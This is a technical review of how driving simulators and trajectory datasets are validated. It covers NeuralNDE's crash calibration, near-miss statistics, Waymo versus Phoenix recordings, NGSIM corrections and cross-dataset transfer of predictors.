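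### A simulator for one roundabout

Tables of this kind become unmanageable when many vehicles affect each other. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) uses neural networks instead to model roundabouts. Its main site is a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor with the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. Roadside sensors record every vehicle's position 2.5 times a second, and the researchers also have videos and police reports of crashes, which most public driving datasets lack.

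The simulator, NeuralNDE, repeats three steps every 0.4 seconds:

1. A behaviour network receives the last 2 seconds of all vehicles' movements and predicts the next 2. It gives a bell curve for each vehicle's position, and the simulator draws a position from it.
2. A component called the conflict critic checks whether any vehicles would overlap at the next step. If they would, it accepts the crash with a probability that depends on the type of crash.
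3. If the critic rejects the crash, a safety mapping network moves the vehicles apart.

The behaviour network learned from the recorded traffic. During its training, another network, the discriminator, learned to tell simulated movements from recorded ones, and the behaviour network was penalised whenever its movements were easy to tell from the recorded ones.

The safety mapping network learned to imitate a simple rule, not human drivers. Yan (2023) explains in his doctoral thesis, *Simulating Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicles*, that the training data were random arrangements of vehicles, in which the rule pushed overlapping vehicles apart, each along its own heading. The last-moment evasive manoeuvres in NeuralNDE are therefore engineered, whereas the driving that leads up to them comes from human data.

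### Setting the crash rate

The researchers chose the critic's acceptance probabilities to match real crash records. They first used one probability for all crashes, ran the simulator, and updated the probability:

new probability = old probability × (real crash rate / simulated crash rate)

If the critic accepts 1% of crashes and the simulated crash rate is five times the real one, the next acceptance probability is 0.2%. The researchers repeated this until the two rates were close. They then multiplied the acceptance probability for each type of crash by the ratio of its real share to its simulated share. If rear-end collisions made up 40% of simulated crashes and 20% of real ones, their acceptance probability would halve.

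After this calibration, NeuralNDE had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout, and the distribution of crash types also matched closely. Both results are weak evidence of realistic behaviour, because the same procedure would work for simulated drivers who never looked before entering. They would cause many more potential crashes, but the critic would reject more of them.

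The human data also include too few crashes to confirm such close agreement. According to Yan's thesis, the real rate comes from 14 crashes over about 75 days in 2021, between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.0 per 10,000 km, and a simulated rate of 0.8 or 1.9 would have been just as compatible with the evidence.

The thesis also tests the model without some of its parts. Without the safety mapping network, the crash rate was several orders of magnitude too high, although ordinary driving looked as realistic as before. The distributions of speed and of distance between vehicles were slightly closer to the recordings than the full model's. Good statistics for ordinary driving therefore do not guarantee a plausible crash rate. With the safety mapping network but without the critic, the crash rate no longer had a calibrated target and the mix of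 crash types was badly wrong.

### Statistics that the researchers did not calibrate

A better test of NeuralNDE is whether it matches statistics that nobody adjusted. Yan and colleagues compare distributions by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap:

Hellinger distance = √(½ × Σ (√p − √q)²)

Here p and q are the human and simulated shares in each bin. The thesis gives these distances, with the rule-based simulator SUMO for comparison where available:

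| Statistic at the Ann Arbor roundabout | NeuralNDE | SUMO | Calibrated to crash records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.040 | 0.189 | No |
| Distance between vehicles | 0.031 | 0.172 | No |
| Distance to the nearest conflicting vehicle when yielding | 0.037 | 0.148 | No |
| Speed of that vehicle | 0.033 | 0.171 | No |
| Type of crash | 0.019 | | Yes |
| Severity of crash | 0.082 | | No |
| Distance between vehicles, below 10 m only | 0.047 | | No |
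| Post-encroachment time (PET) | 0.070 | | No |

The first four rows are good evidence that NeuralNDE reproduces ordinary driving at this roundabout better than SUMO does. NeuralNDE also reproduced which exits drivers take, although its vehicles have no assigned destination. The amount of traffic is less informative, because the researchers set the arrival rate from the recordings.

The yielding statistics cover only part of gap acceptance. A vehicle counts as yielding if it slows to below 5 mph (2.2 metres per second) in the area just before the roundabout, so the statistics describe the traffic in front of drivers who waited. An acceptance curve would also need data on drivers who entered without slowing that much.

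Crash severity is a real test because the researchers did not adjust it. They estimated the change in speed in each simulated crash and converted that into an injury level. Of the 520 crashes in police reports from 2016 to 2020, 498 caused no injury, 22 caused minor injuries and none caused anything worse. The Hellinger distance between the simulated and reported injury levels is 0.082, which could mean that about 1% or about 10% of simulated crashes caused injury, compared with 4% in the reports. Yan and colleagues also report a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.024, which fits only the higher figure. Simulated crashes thus appear to cause injury more than twice as often as real ones. The cause may be the conversion to injury levels, or simulated drivers braking too little before impact.

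The PET result is the study's closest thing to a test of near-misses, but the Hellinger distance is a poor measure for rare events. If 0.1% of human encounters and 0.3% of simulated ones were near-misses, and the rest of the distribution matched perfectly, the distance would be only 0.016, less than any value in the table. A distance of 0.070 could therefore include a threefold error in the near-miss rate, or it could come entirely from ordinary encounters with long PETs.

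The behaviour network alone crashes at least a hundred times too often, so the safety mapping network has to prevent about a hundred crashes for each one that the critic accepts. It does so in the last 0.4 seconds, which turns each prevented crash into a very close pass. Real traffic also has many more close passes than crashes, but the calibration fixes only the number of crashes. Counting encounters with a PET below half a second, in real traffic and in the simulator, would show whether the number of close passes is also right.

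Yan and colleagues also tested NeuralNDE on simulated traffic, for which they knew the true behaviour exactly. They trained it on traffic generated by SUMO at a four-way stop and a roundabout, with rule-based driving on the roads between them. The Hellinger distances for PET were 0.078 at the four-way stop and 0.116 at the roundabout, and those for vehicles less than 10 metres apart were 0.127 and 0.160. All four are larger than the corresponding distances at the real roundabout. SUMO's positions contain no camera errors, so these differences come from the model or from how the researchers connected the two areas.

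### Adjusting human errors to match crash records

The group's latest method adjusts the mistakes that lead to a crash instead of accepting or rejecting the crash itself. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from studies that attribute 41% of crashes to errors of recognition, such as not seeing another car, 33% to bad decisions, 11% to poor execution and 7% to sleep. An error in the simulator means that a driver ignores one of the six nearest vehicles for some time, so the simulator has no direct counterpart to a driver who sees the oncoming car but misjudges the gap.

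Each kind of error has a probability, and the calibration multiplies it by a factor I. The method assumes that crashes increase in proportion to errors:

simulated rate of crash type k = Σ (contribution of error i to type k × Iᵢ)

Suppose the simulator produces 4 rear-end crashes and 3 angle crashes per million miles, and real traffic produces 3 of each.

| Crashes per million miles | Caused by ignoring the car ahead | Caused by ignoring a crossing car | Simulated total | Real total |
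|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| At an angle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Multiplying the first error by 0.6 and the second by 1.2 solves the problem. Rear-end crashes then come to 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 1.2 = 3, and angle crashes to 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 1.2 = 3.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the proportionality assumption holds only locally. Some crashes need two mistakes, such as one driver pulling out without looking and the other failing to brake. If each mistake has a probability of 1%, both occur together in 0.01% of encounters. Doubling both probabilities quadruples this rate to 0.04%, rather than doubling it. The researchers therefore restrict each factor to between 0.5 and 2, run the simulator again, and recalculate until the crash statistics settle.

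Repeating the calculation solves the problem of proportionality, but different sets of errors can still produce the same crash records. Drivers who often ignore the car ahead for one second could cause as many rear-end crashes as drivers who ignore it rarely but for four seconds, though they would probably have many more near-misses. Near-miss counts could therefore help to distinguish between these sets of errors, provided the researchers did not also use them for calibration.

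*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track. The simulator was calibrated to crash records, and its crash rate was 2.93 per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash data. The researchers take this match as confirmation that the simulator is realistic, but they had no real data to check its traffic density, speed or waiting time at signals, which the calibration did not target.

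The Michigan crash rate may also be the wrong target for Mcity. It is about 0.019 crashes per 10,000 km, and the rate at the Ann Arbor roundabout was 65 times as high. That roundabout is an extreme case, but Mcity has six signalised junctions and three roundabouts in a small area, and such a network probably has more crashes per mile than an average road in the state.

These errors matter because of how the group tests automated vehicles. Crashes are so rare that the simulator deliberately makes dangerous manoeuvres more frequent and then gives each resulting crash a smaller weight:

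weight = natural probability of the manoeuvre / raised probability

If a dangerous cut-in naturally happens once in 10,000 opportunities and the test raises this to once in 10, each crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash. The natural probability comes from the model of human driving. If that probability is three times too high, the estimated number of crashes from these cut-ins will be too.

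Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system, and estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Even if errors in the simulated traffic made this estimate three times too high, the system would still crash hundreds of times as often as people do. For an automated vehicle with a crash rate close to the human rate, an error of that size could change whether it appears safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

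### A risk setting for the whole roundabout

In *RADE*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) from the same group let the user choose how dangerous the traffic should be. Their model generates the next 3.2 seconds for all vehicles together, given a risk setting between 0 and 1. It learned what the setting means from recordings of the German roundabout in the rounD dataset. The researchers labelled each recorded scene by its shortest PET:

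risk = exp(−5 × max(0, PET / 3.2 − 0.05))

A PET of 0.93 seconds gives a risk of 0.3, and any PET up to 0.16 seconds gives a risk of 1. Raising the risk setting from 0.3 to 1 more than doubled the density of PETs below 0.4 seconds, from 0.030 to 0.064. When the researchers increased traffic along with the risk, the density rose from 0.024 to 0.075.

The risk setting is defined by PET, so this increase shows that the control works but is not independent evidence of realistic near-misses. The distances between vehicles and the yielding behaviour matched the recordings closely at all risk settings, while the share of 30-second simulations with a crash rose from 20.6% to 50.6%. The distance and yielding statistics are therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the traffic is.

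Even the lowest of these crash rates, 20.6% per 30 seconds, is far above the human rate. It amounts to a crash about every two and a half minutes at the simulated roundabout, compared with one every 64 daytime hours at the real, accident-prone roundabout in Ann Arbor. Part of the difference is deliberate, because even a setting of 0.3 targets a PET of about 0.9 seconds somewhere in the scene. RADE is therefore useful for finding situations that an automated vehicle handles badly, but its crash frequencies cannot be used to estimate real ones.

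### Safer vehicles with less realistic margins

A simulator can also produce too few close encounters. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared learned traffic with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the car-following formula that also controlled the reactive traffic in the self-play tests. They used nuPlan, a benchmark for the planning software of automated vehicles. In each 8-second simulation, the same learned planner drove the automated vehicle, and a different model controlled the traffic around it. They then compared the simulated and recorded histograms of time to collision (TTC).

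| Traffic model | TTC divergence from the recordings (× 0.01) | Collisions between surrounding vehicles | Collisions with the automated vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic, replayed | | 0.40% | 1.53% |
| IDM | 6.15 | 0.17% | 2.33% |
| FDM-N, learned, does not react | 6.20 | 0.68% | 8.92% |
| Nexus, learned, reacts | 1.80 | 0.42% | 1.75% |
| nuPlan-R, learned, reacts | 1.49 | 0.44% | 1.45% |

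The IDM vehicles collided with each other least often, and they never left the road. But their TTC divergence was about four times that of the nuPlan-R model, so their safety margins differed much more from those of human drivers. They also hit the automated vehicle more often than the nuPlan-R vehicles did. As in the self-play tests, IDM responds to the vehicle ahead but not to cars approaching from the side.

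IDM and FDM-N have almost the same TTC divergence, although FDM-N vehicles collide with each other four times as often. The divergence measures how far a model's TTC histogram is from the recorded one, but not whether the model produces too many short TTCs or too few. To tell which, a reader would also need the share of TTCs below a threshold, such as 1.5 seconds, for each model and for the recordings.

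The recorded traffic's collision rate of 0.40% is also a poor target, because most of those collisions are probably false, like the ones Cornelisse found in Waymo's recordings. IDM's lower rate may therefore be closer to the true collision rate. The nuPlan-R model has a further advantage, because it controls only the vehicles that interact most with the automated one, while the others follow their recorded paths. If the histogram includes those replayed vehicles, they partly explain why it resembles the recorded one.

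### How the choice of score affects the ranking

Two common scores can rank models in opposite orders when short PETs are rare. In an invented example, 1% of human encounters have a PET below 1 second. Model A almost never produces such encounters but otherwise matches the human data almost perfectly. Model B produces the right share of them but too many encounters with PETs between 1 and 2 seconds.

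| | Human drivers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET below 1 s | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| PET from 1 to 2 s | 29% | 30% | 34% |
| PET above 2 s | 70% | 69.99% | 65% |
| KS statistic | | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| Negative log-likelihood of the human data | 0.655 | 0.691 | 0.660 |

Model A scores better on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, because its cumulative shares differ from the human ones by at most one percentage point. Model B scores better on negative log-likelihood, because model A gives each human near-miss a probability of 1 in 10,000, which the logarithm turns into a large penalty. Model B is the better model for testing an automated vehicle in dangerous encounters, since model A produces only a hundredth as many near-misses as people have.

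But likelihood is also more sensitive to faults in the recordings. If a tracking error creates a false PET of 0.1 seconds, a model that correctly gives such an encounter almost no probability receives the same large penalty. A few false encounters would hardly change the KS statistic. An analyst who uses likelihood should therefore watch the videos of the encounters that contribute most to the score.

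### How many encounters a test needs

No score can make up for too few near-misses in the human data. If 1 in 1,000 human interactions is a near-miss, a recording of 2,000 interactions will contain two on average. Suppose a simulated driver has a near-miss in 3 of every 1,000 interactions, three times the true rate. Researchers can measure the simulated rate as precisely as they like by running the simulator for longer, but they have only about two recorded near-misses to compare it with.

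At the simulator's rate, 2,000 interactions would contain six near-misses on average. The chance of two or fewer is

e⁻⁶ × (1 + 6 + 6²/2) = 0.062

or about 6%, so the usual 5% threshold would not rule out a model that is three times too dangerous. Read the other way, two near-misses in 2,000 interactions are compatible with a true rate from about 0.1 to 3.6 per 1,000.

| Simulator's near-miss rate, relative to humans | Interactions needed from each source |
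|---|---|
| 3 times as high | About 9,000 |
| 20% higher | About 430,000 |

The table gives the approximate sample sizes needed to detect the difference four times out of five, with equal numbers of human and simulated interactions and a human rate of 1 in 1,000. The sizes are calculated as if the interactions were independent. In real recordings, near-misses tend to cluster, for example when a queue blocks a roundabout exit and several drivers in a row squeeze past, so larger samples are needed.

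This limit explains why researchers rely on crash records that cover years. The 520 police-reported crashes in Ann Arbor give fairly precise shares for the different crash types, but the crash rate is less precise because it is based on only 14 crashes. Police reports contain no trajectories, so they provide no information about near-misses. Sensors at a fixed site can record enough near-misses within months, but only from one junction, with its particular layout and local habits.

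### Thresholds and position errors

A looser threshold gives more events, but they are less closely related to crashes. Yan and colleagues count vehicles up to 10 metres apart as being in a near-miss situation. At a busy two-lane roundabout, this includes cars queuing to enter and cars side by side in adjacent lanes. Wang and colleagues focus on PETs below 1 second because earlier research linked that range to crash risk. Their method compares any two vehicles that occupy the same patch of road in turn, so a car closely following another also produces a short PET, about 0.8 seconds at 5 metres per second and a distance of 4 metres. Counting following and crossing paths separately would prevent ordinary queues from outweighing the dangerous entries.

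The time step also limits how precisely PETs can be measured. NeuralNDE and RADE both use steps of 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 10 metres per second moves 4 metres, more than its own length in these simulations. PETs below 0.4 seconds all fall within a single step, so without interpolation an analyst cannot tell a PET of 0.1 seconds from one of 0.3.

Errors in the recorded positions increase the apparent number of near-misses. At 5 metres per second, an error of half a metre changes the PET by 0.1 seconds. Such errors are as likely to lengthen a PET as to shorten it, but there are many more ordinary encounters than near-misses, so the errors move more encounters below the near-miss threshold than above it. In this invented example, errors move 10% of the encounters in each PET band into the band below and 10% into the band above, except that none can move below zero.

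| PET | True encounters | Measured encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 s | 1 | 1 − 0.1 + 1 = 1.9 |
| 0.5 to 1 s | 10 | 10 − 2 + 0.1 + 5 = 13.1 |
| 1 to 1.5 s | 50 | Depends on the next band |

The recording contains almost twice as many encounters below 0.5 seconds as really happened. Simulated positions have no measurement error, so a simulator that matched the true human near-miss rate would appear to have about half as many near-misses as people. If researchers calibrated it to the recorded count, its drivers would have almost twice as many near-misses as real ones. Researchers can correct for this by estimating the position error, for example by driving a car with precise satellite positioning past the sensors, and adding random errors of the same size to the simulated positions before counting. They can also report the counts at several thresholds. If the simulator matches the recordings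 at 1.5 seconds and has too few encounters only below 0.5 seconds, measurement error is a plausible explanation. A shortfall at every threshold suggests that the simulated drivers are too cautious.

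## Waymo's public recordings against an independent recording in Phoenix

Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, compared the recordings used in Waymo's simulation challenge with their own helicopter video of driverless taxis in Phoenix, Arizona. They conclude that Waymo's data contain too few short headways and too little hard braking, so a model trained on them would learn to drive too calmly. Most of their evidence concerns automated cars rather than human drivers, and it is weaker than it appears from the published p-values.

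### The two recordings

| | Waymo Open Motion Dataset | Phoenix recording |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Laser scanners and cameras on Waymo's cars | 8K camera on a helicopter at 500 feet (150 m) |
| Place | Several US cities | Phoenix and Chandler, Arizona |
| Date | Before 2021 | Late January 2023, 11 a.m. to 5 p.m., sunny |
| Length | 103,354 clips of 20 seconds | Runs of about 12 miles (19 km) |
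| Published error estimate | None | Yes |

Waymo has added maps, laser data and camera data since the first release in 2021, but the clips are the same. Its software calculates the tracks after the drive, estimating a vehicle's position at each moment from the frames before and after it. This removes jitter but can also reduce real peaks in the data. If a driver brakes at 6 metres per second squared for half a second and a filter averages over a full second, the peak falls to 3.

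For the Phoenix video, Zhang and colleagues trained software to detect and track vehicles, then measured its error. They marked 40 points along 2.2 km of road and noted the frame in which a car passed each one. In 60 comparisons, the tracked distance between two points differed from the true distance by 0.28 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 1.08 metres. The distance between two cars contains two such errors, so its standard deviation is √2 × 1.08, or about 1.5 metres, which is large for a queue, where cars stand only a few metres apart.

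### Human drivers leaving a queue

The first test compares discharge headways, the times between successive queued vehicles crossing the stop line after the light turns green. The researchers measured these frame by frame in the Phoenix video, with an error of about 0.03 seconds. Because the Phoenix sample was small, they also compared human drivers in Waymo's data with those in an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, who filmed three US junctions with traffic cameras.

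| Position in queue | Waymo's data, mean headway (number) | Traffic cameras, mean headway (number) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.89 s (1,031) | 2.31 s (470) | 0.58 s |
| 3 | 2.49 s (448) | 2.11 s (448) | 0.38 s |
| 4 | 2.15 s (207) | 1.99 s (430) | 0.16 s |
| 5 | 2.17 s (70) | 1.89 s (409) | 0.28 s |
| 6 | 2.21 s (23) | 1.86 s (393) | 0.35 s |

All five differences are statistically significant. Added together, they put the sixth car across the line 1.75 seconds later in Waymo's data.

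Smoothing is unlikely to explain the 0.58-second difference in headway. Suppose two cars start 1 metre and 8 metres behind the line and accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and a filter blurs their positions with a standard deviation of half a second. While the cars accelerate, the blur shifts their recorded positions forward by 0.25 metres. The first car then appears to cross 0.13 seconds early and the second 0.04 seconds early, which lengthens the headway by less than 0.1 seconds.

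Differences between the junctions are a more likely cause. The cameras recorded 84% as many headways at position 6 as at position 2, so the queues they filmed were nearly always long. In Waymo's data the figure is 2%, partly because a 20-second clip often ends before the sixth car has crossed. Drivers may start more quickly at busy junctions, in which case both sets of headways are correct.

The headways of people driving behind other people did not differ significantly between Waymo's data and the Phoenix video (p = 0.125). The Phoenix sample is small, so this does not show that the headways are equal. The evidence of a difference among human drivers therefore comes from Lin and colleagues' three junctions, not from Phoenix.

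### Stops and lane changes by Waymo's own cars

The other tests cover only the automated cars, because Zhang and colleagues expected them to drive more uniformly than people. Two accurate recordings of these cars should therefore agree closely.

| Compared with Waymo's data | Who drove | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 470 headways from traffic cameras (position 2) | People behind people | Below 0.001 |
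| Headways in the Phoenix video | People behind people | 0.125 |
| 38 stops behind a leader in Phoenix | Automated cars | Below 0.0001 |
| 13 lane changes in Phoenix | Automated cars | 0.0086 |

The researchers counted a stop when the automated car and the vehicle ahead both moved at less than 1 metre per second for at least 1 second. They traced each stop back to the start of braking and kept up to 10 seconds of it, which gave 38 stops in Phoenix and 775 in Waymo's data. For lane changes, they required one vehicle ahead and another behind in the target lane, and kept the 3 seconds before and after the car crossed the marking. They compared 13 lane changes from Phoenix with 200 from Waymo's data.

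The cars recorded in Phoenix had nobody at the wheel, while Waymo's *Motion* page describes its clips as an unlabelled mixture of manual and autonomous driving. Human test drivers therefore probably made some of the 775 stops, so the two recordings could differ even if both were perfectly accurate.

The 38 Phoenix stops are also longer on average, at 9.0 seconds each (3,434 time steps of 0.1 seconds in total), compared with 6.3 seconds for the 775 Waymo stops. Some Waymo clips probably begin after the car has started to brake. The recorded stop then starts at a lower speed and looks different from a complete one, even if the car braked in the same way.

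### Comparing two stops by dynamic time warping

Two cars may brake identically but start at different moments. Suppose car A's speed at five successive moments is 6, 4, 2, 0 and 0 metres per second, and car B's is 6, 6, 4, 2 and 0. Their speeds differ by 0, 2, 2, 2 and 0 at those moments, a total of 6, although the only difference is that B brakes one step later.

Dynamic time warping allows one moment in either series to match several in the other. The first moments of A and B must match each other, as must the last, and the matching must include every moment and never go backwards. Here, A's first reading matches both of B's 6s, the 4 in A matches the 4 in B, the 2 in A matches the 2 in B, and both of A's 0s match B's last reading. The total difference is 0.

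To find the best matching, a program fills in a table in which each cell holds the lowest total so far:

C(i, j) = d(i, j) + min[C(i − 1, j), C(i, j − 1), C(i − 1, j − 1)]

Here d(i, j) is the difference between moment i of one stop and moment j of the other. Zhang and colleagues calculate it from the distance to the vehicle ahead, the difference in speed and the car's own speed, each divided by its standard deviation so that metres and metres per second count equally. They take the square root of the total in the last cell, then divide by the number of matches. For lane changes they use six quantities, including the distances to the vehicles ahead and behind in the new lane, and let the matching shift by at most two frames.

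Warping largely removes differences in reaction time. If one car brakes a second later than another, their speeds still match perfectly after warping, and the delay shows up only in the shorter gap to the vehicle ahead. The warping distance also has no physical unit, so a value of 0.2 can't be converted into seconds of headway or metres of spacing.

### Removing the Phoenix error with SIMEX

Tracking errors make every Phoenix stop look a little less like every Waymo stop, which inflates the distances. Simulation–extrapolation (SIMEX) estimates what the distance would be without them, by making the errors worse and then working backwards:

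1. Calculate the distance from the data as they are. Call the variance of the error 1 unit.
2. Add random errors drawn from the measured ones, so that the variance is 2 units, and calculate the average distance over many repetitions.
3. Do the same with a variance of 3 units.
4. Draw a quadratic curve through the three results and follow it back to a variance of 0.

If the three distances are T₀, T₁ and T₂, the curve gives

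corrected distance = 3T₀ − 3T₁ + T₂

With invented distances of 0.50, 0.58 and 0.64, the corrected distance is 1.50 − 1.74 + 0.64 = 0.40.

The method works only if the added errors behave like the real ones, and here they probably do not. Zhang and colleagues add an independent error at every time step, so a car's position jumps by about a metre ten times a second. Real tracking errors drift slowly, as the researchers note when they describe their positions as smoothed. Their speed error is probably also too small, because they divide the error in distance by the time taken, which was more than 17 seconds in three quarters of the comparisons. An error of 1 metre over 20 seconds is only 0.05 metres per second, but a position error that changes by 0.05 metres within 0.1 seconds makes the speed wrong by 0.5 metres per second.

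SIMEX also corrects only the Phoenix data. Waymo publishes no error estimate, so any flattening of hard braking in its data remains in the comparison.

### 29,450 distances from 38 stops

Zhang and colleagues calculated the corrected distance from each Phoenix stop to each Waymo stop (38 × 775 = 29,450 distances) and between every pair of Waymo stops (299,925 distances). The Phoenix–Waymo distances were larger by 0.2231 on average. To test whether chance could explain this, they pooled the distances, randomly relabelled them 5,000 times and recalculated the difference each time. No relabelling produced a difference as large, and they report p < 0.0001. Even if the test is otherwise valid, 5,000 relabellings support only about p = 0.0002.

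The larger problem is that the 29,450 distances are not independent, because each Phoenix stop contributes 775 of them. In an invented example, one stop in ten is unusual in both recordings. An unusual stop is at a distance of 2 from every other stop, and ordinary stops are at a distance of 1 from each other. A sample of 38 stops then contains 3.8 unusual ones on average and has a 53% chance of containing four or more. When it does, the test on 29,450 distances gives a significant difference at the 5% level, even though the cars in both recordings drive in the same way.

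The remedy is to relabel whole stops instead of individual distances, so that all 775 distances from a stop get the same label. Even the stops are not fully independent, because the researchers found only 16 cases in Phoenix of an automated car following another vehicle. The 38 stops must therefore include several by the same car behind the same leader.

The lane changes have the same problem, with 2,600 distances from 13 episodes. If the researchers relabelled single distances, as they describe, the p-value of 0.0086 implies that the distances have a standard deviation of about 3.6, 20 times the reported difference of 0.18. The difference between the recordings would then be tiny compared with the ordinary variation between lane changes. Zhang and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to the size of the effect than to this p-value.

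A second analysis of the stops, based on a table of probabilities, has different faults. The researchers sorted speed, relative speed and spacing into 4,096 combinations and tabulated how often a Waymo stop moved from one combination to the next. The average probability of a step was 0.75 for the Waymo stops and 0.63 for the Phoenix ones, and 5 of the 38 Phoenix stops were very improbable as a whole. But the Waymo stops had an advantage because the table was built from them. The 0.63 also does not fit the published formula, which spreads each Phoenix observation over neighbouring combinations to allow for error. With a spacing error of 1.5 metres and bins 1 metre wide, at most 26% of an observation falls in any one bin, so the formula cannot give a probability above 0.26.

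Neither analysis directly tests the conclusion that the Phoenix driving lies outside the range of Waymo's data. A direct test would check whether each Phoenix stop differs more from the most similar Waymo stop than a Waymo stop usually differs from the other Waymo stop most similar to it.

### Other differences between the recordings

In their 2026 revision, Zhang and colleagues stress that the comparison is not a controlled experiment and name three other possible causes of the differences:

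- Waymo's driving software changed between the two recordings.
- The roads and the mix of traffic differ between cities.
- A helicopter camera and a car's own sensors measure and smooth movement differently.

The paper states that it cannot attribute the differences to any one of these, but its conclusion attributes them to behaviour rather than data quality because they remain after the SIMEX correction. That does not follow, because SIMEX does not correct for Waymo's smoothing.

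The choice of footage may also matter. The researchers picked downtown Phoenix for its challenging situations and kept only the information-rich interactions from the helicopter video. Both choices favour dense traffic, short headways and hard braking.

### Two decades of corrections to the Californian recordings

Researchers have had far longer to examine NGSIM, the motorway recordings used in the Californian merging tests. In 2006 the Federal Highway Administration presented them as the most detailed and accurate field data. *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008) smoothed the tracks before calculating accelerations, time gaps and time to collision (TTC). It showed that the spread of accelerations depended on the width of the smoothing window, so an analyst's choice of window could change how hard the recorded drivers seemed to brake.

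Krajewski and colleagues list false collisions and physically impossible speeds and accelerations among the faults of the raw tracks. In *Making NGSIM data usable for studies on traffic flow theory*, Montanino and Punzo proposed rebuilding the short stretches that contain impossible accelerations, then filtering out the remaining random noise, while keeping each track consistent with itself. Montanino and Punzo (2015), in *Trajectory data reconstruction and simulation-based validation against macroscopic traffic patterns*, showed that the accuracy of the tracks changes how driver models behave. They also point out that the true paths are unknown, so nobody can check directly whether the repaired tracks are closer to them. Their published repair covers one of the six quarter-hours on the two motorways, I-80 from 4:00 to 4:15 p.m., and *Software and Data* lists it for download.

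The original video allows a better check than the tracks alone. Coifman and Li (2017), in *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset*, warned that the data had become the standard source for traffic research even though a growing minority of researchers had found unrealistic relationships in them. Coifman later re-extracted the vehicles from the video by hand and found scale errors in the projections that convert camera images to road positions. The new version contains 23% more vehicles and follows them over a 14% longer distance.

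Some of the additional vehicles may come from the longer coverage, but any that the original software missed would distort gap-acceptance statistics. When a tracker loses a car between two others, two short gaps become a single long one. A driver who sensibly refused both then appears to have refused a long gap, and a model trained on that record learns to be too cautious.

*Spatial-Temporal Map Vehicle Trajectory Detection Using Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) plotted the NGSIM tracks back onto the I-80 video and found that some drifted away from their vehicles. The original method also assumed that everything in the picture lies flat on the road, which misplaces tall lorries. The plots showed errors at almost every shockwave, a wave of braking that travels backwards through dense traffic. Drivers brake hard and close up in these waves, so the errors occur where they affect a near-miss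 count most.

### Predictors moved to unfamiliar data

Researchers can also look for dataset-specific behaviour by training a predictor on one set of recordings and running it on another without further training. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *SSP-DMGTimeNet* with models that predict the speeds of five cars in a row over the next 3 seconds. They trained the models on highD, the German drone recordings, and ran them on the Californian motorway recordings.

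| Average speed error | highD | US-101 | I-80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Int-LSTM, a neural network | 0.10 m/s | 3.34 m/s | 3.72 m/s |
| SSP-DMGTimeNet, the researchers' own network | 0.35 m/s | 1.32 m/s | 1.25 m/s |
| Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula | 0.37 m/s | 0.81 m/s | 0.78 m/s |

Int-LSTM was the best of ten models in Germany and the worst in California. Traffic is much faster in highD, the German dataset, and the researchers kept the German averages for scaling the California inputs, so the network received values unlike any it had trained on. A simple formula with few parameters was less closely fitted to the German data.

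The same experiment shows that a model can transfer well and still not drive like people. Wang and colleagues trained their network to damp disturbances, so that a small change in the first car's speed shrinks as it passes down the row. The network's predictions amplified disturbances in about 4% of the Californian test windows. The recorded drivers amplified them in more than 98% of the windows with a disturbance to follow, though tracking noise may account for some of that. The researchers present the damping as an advantage, and it may be one for controlling automated cars, but a simulator built on this network would produce far fewer traffic jams than occur in California.

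Some transfer failures have little to do with drivers. *Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones* ran a network trained on NGSIM on a Chinese expressway, where its average error was 4.12 metres after 1 second. A constant-speed prediction would be that far off only if the car accelerated or braked at about 8 metres per second squared, close to an emergency stop, so the error suggests a mismatch in units, coordinates or speed range. After brief further training on about 729 vehicles from another stretch, the error at 1 second fell to 0.87 metres.

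Errors grow much less when the recording method stays the same. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) used drone video from several sites. When the researchers moved the strongest rival model from its training site to another expressway, its average error at 5 seconds rose from 0.80 to 0.92 metres, or 14%. Their own model's error rose by 2% to 8%. The sites share a recording method and the same kind of event, so these results are weak evidence about transfer to ordinary traffic elsewhere. They do suggest that much of the loss of accuracy between datasets comes from factors other than local driving habits.

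In the largest of these studies, *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) trained the same predictor on each of 24 datasets and tested it on the other 23, for 552 combinations. Waymo's data were a good training source for many other datasets but were among the hardest to predict. Only models trained on Argoverse or Lyft recordings, which also come from cars with sensors, came reasonably close. Transfer therefore depends on the direction, as it did in *Beyond Features* (2025). There, a network trained on recordings with speeds of up to 150 km/h lost less performance on city data than a city-trained network lost on the faster recordings.

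Westny and colleagues also trained a second network to turn every scene into a list of 32 numbers, which they used to measure the distance between datasets. This distance predicted the ranking of transfer errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. Average speed alone reached 0.62. The margin of error they give for the correlation (0.78 to 0.84) is probably too narrow because the 552 combinations come from only 24 datasets, the same problem that weakens the Phoenix test.

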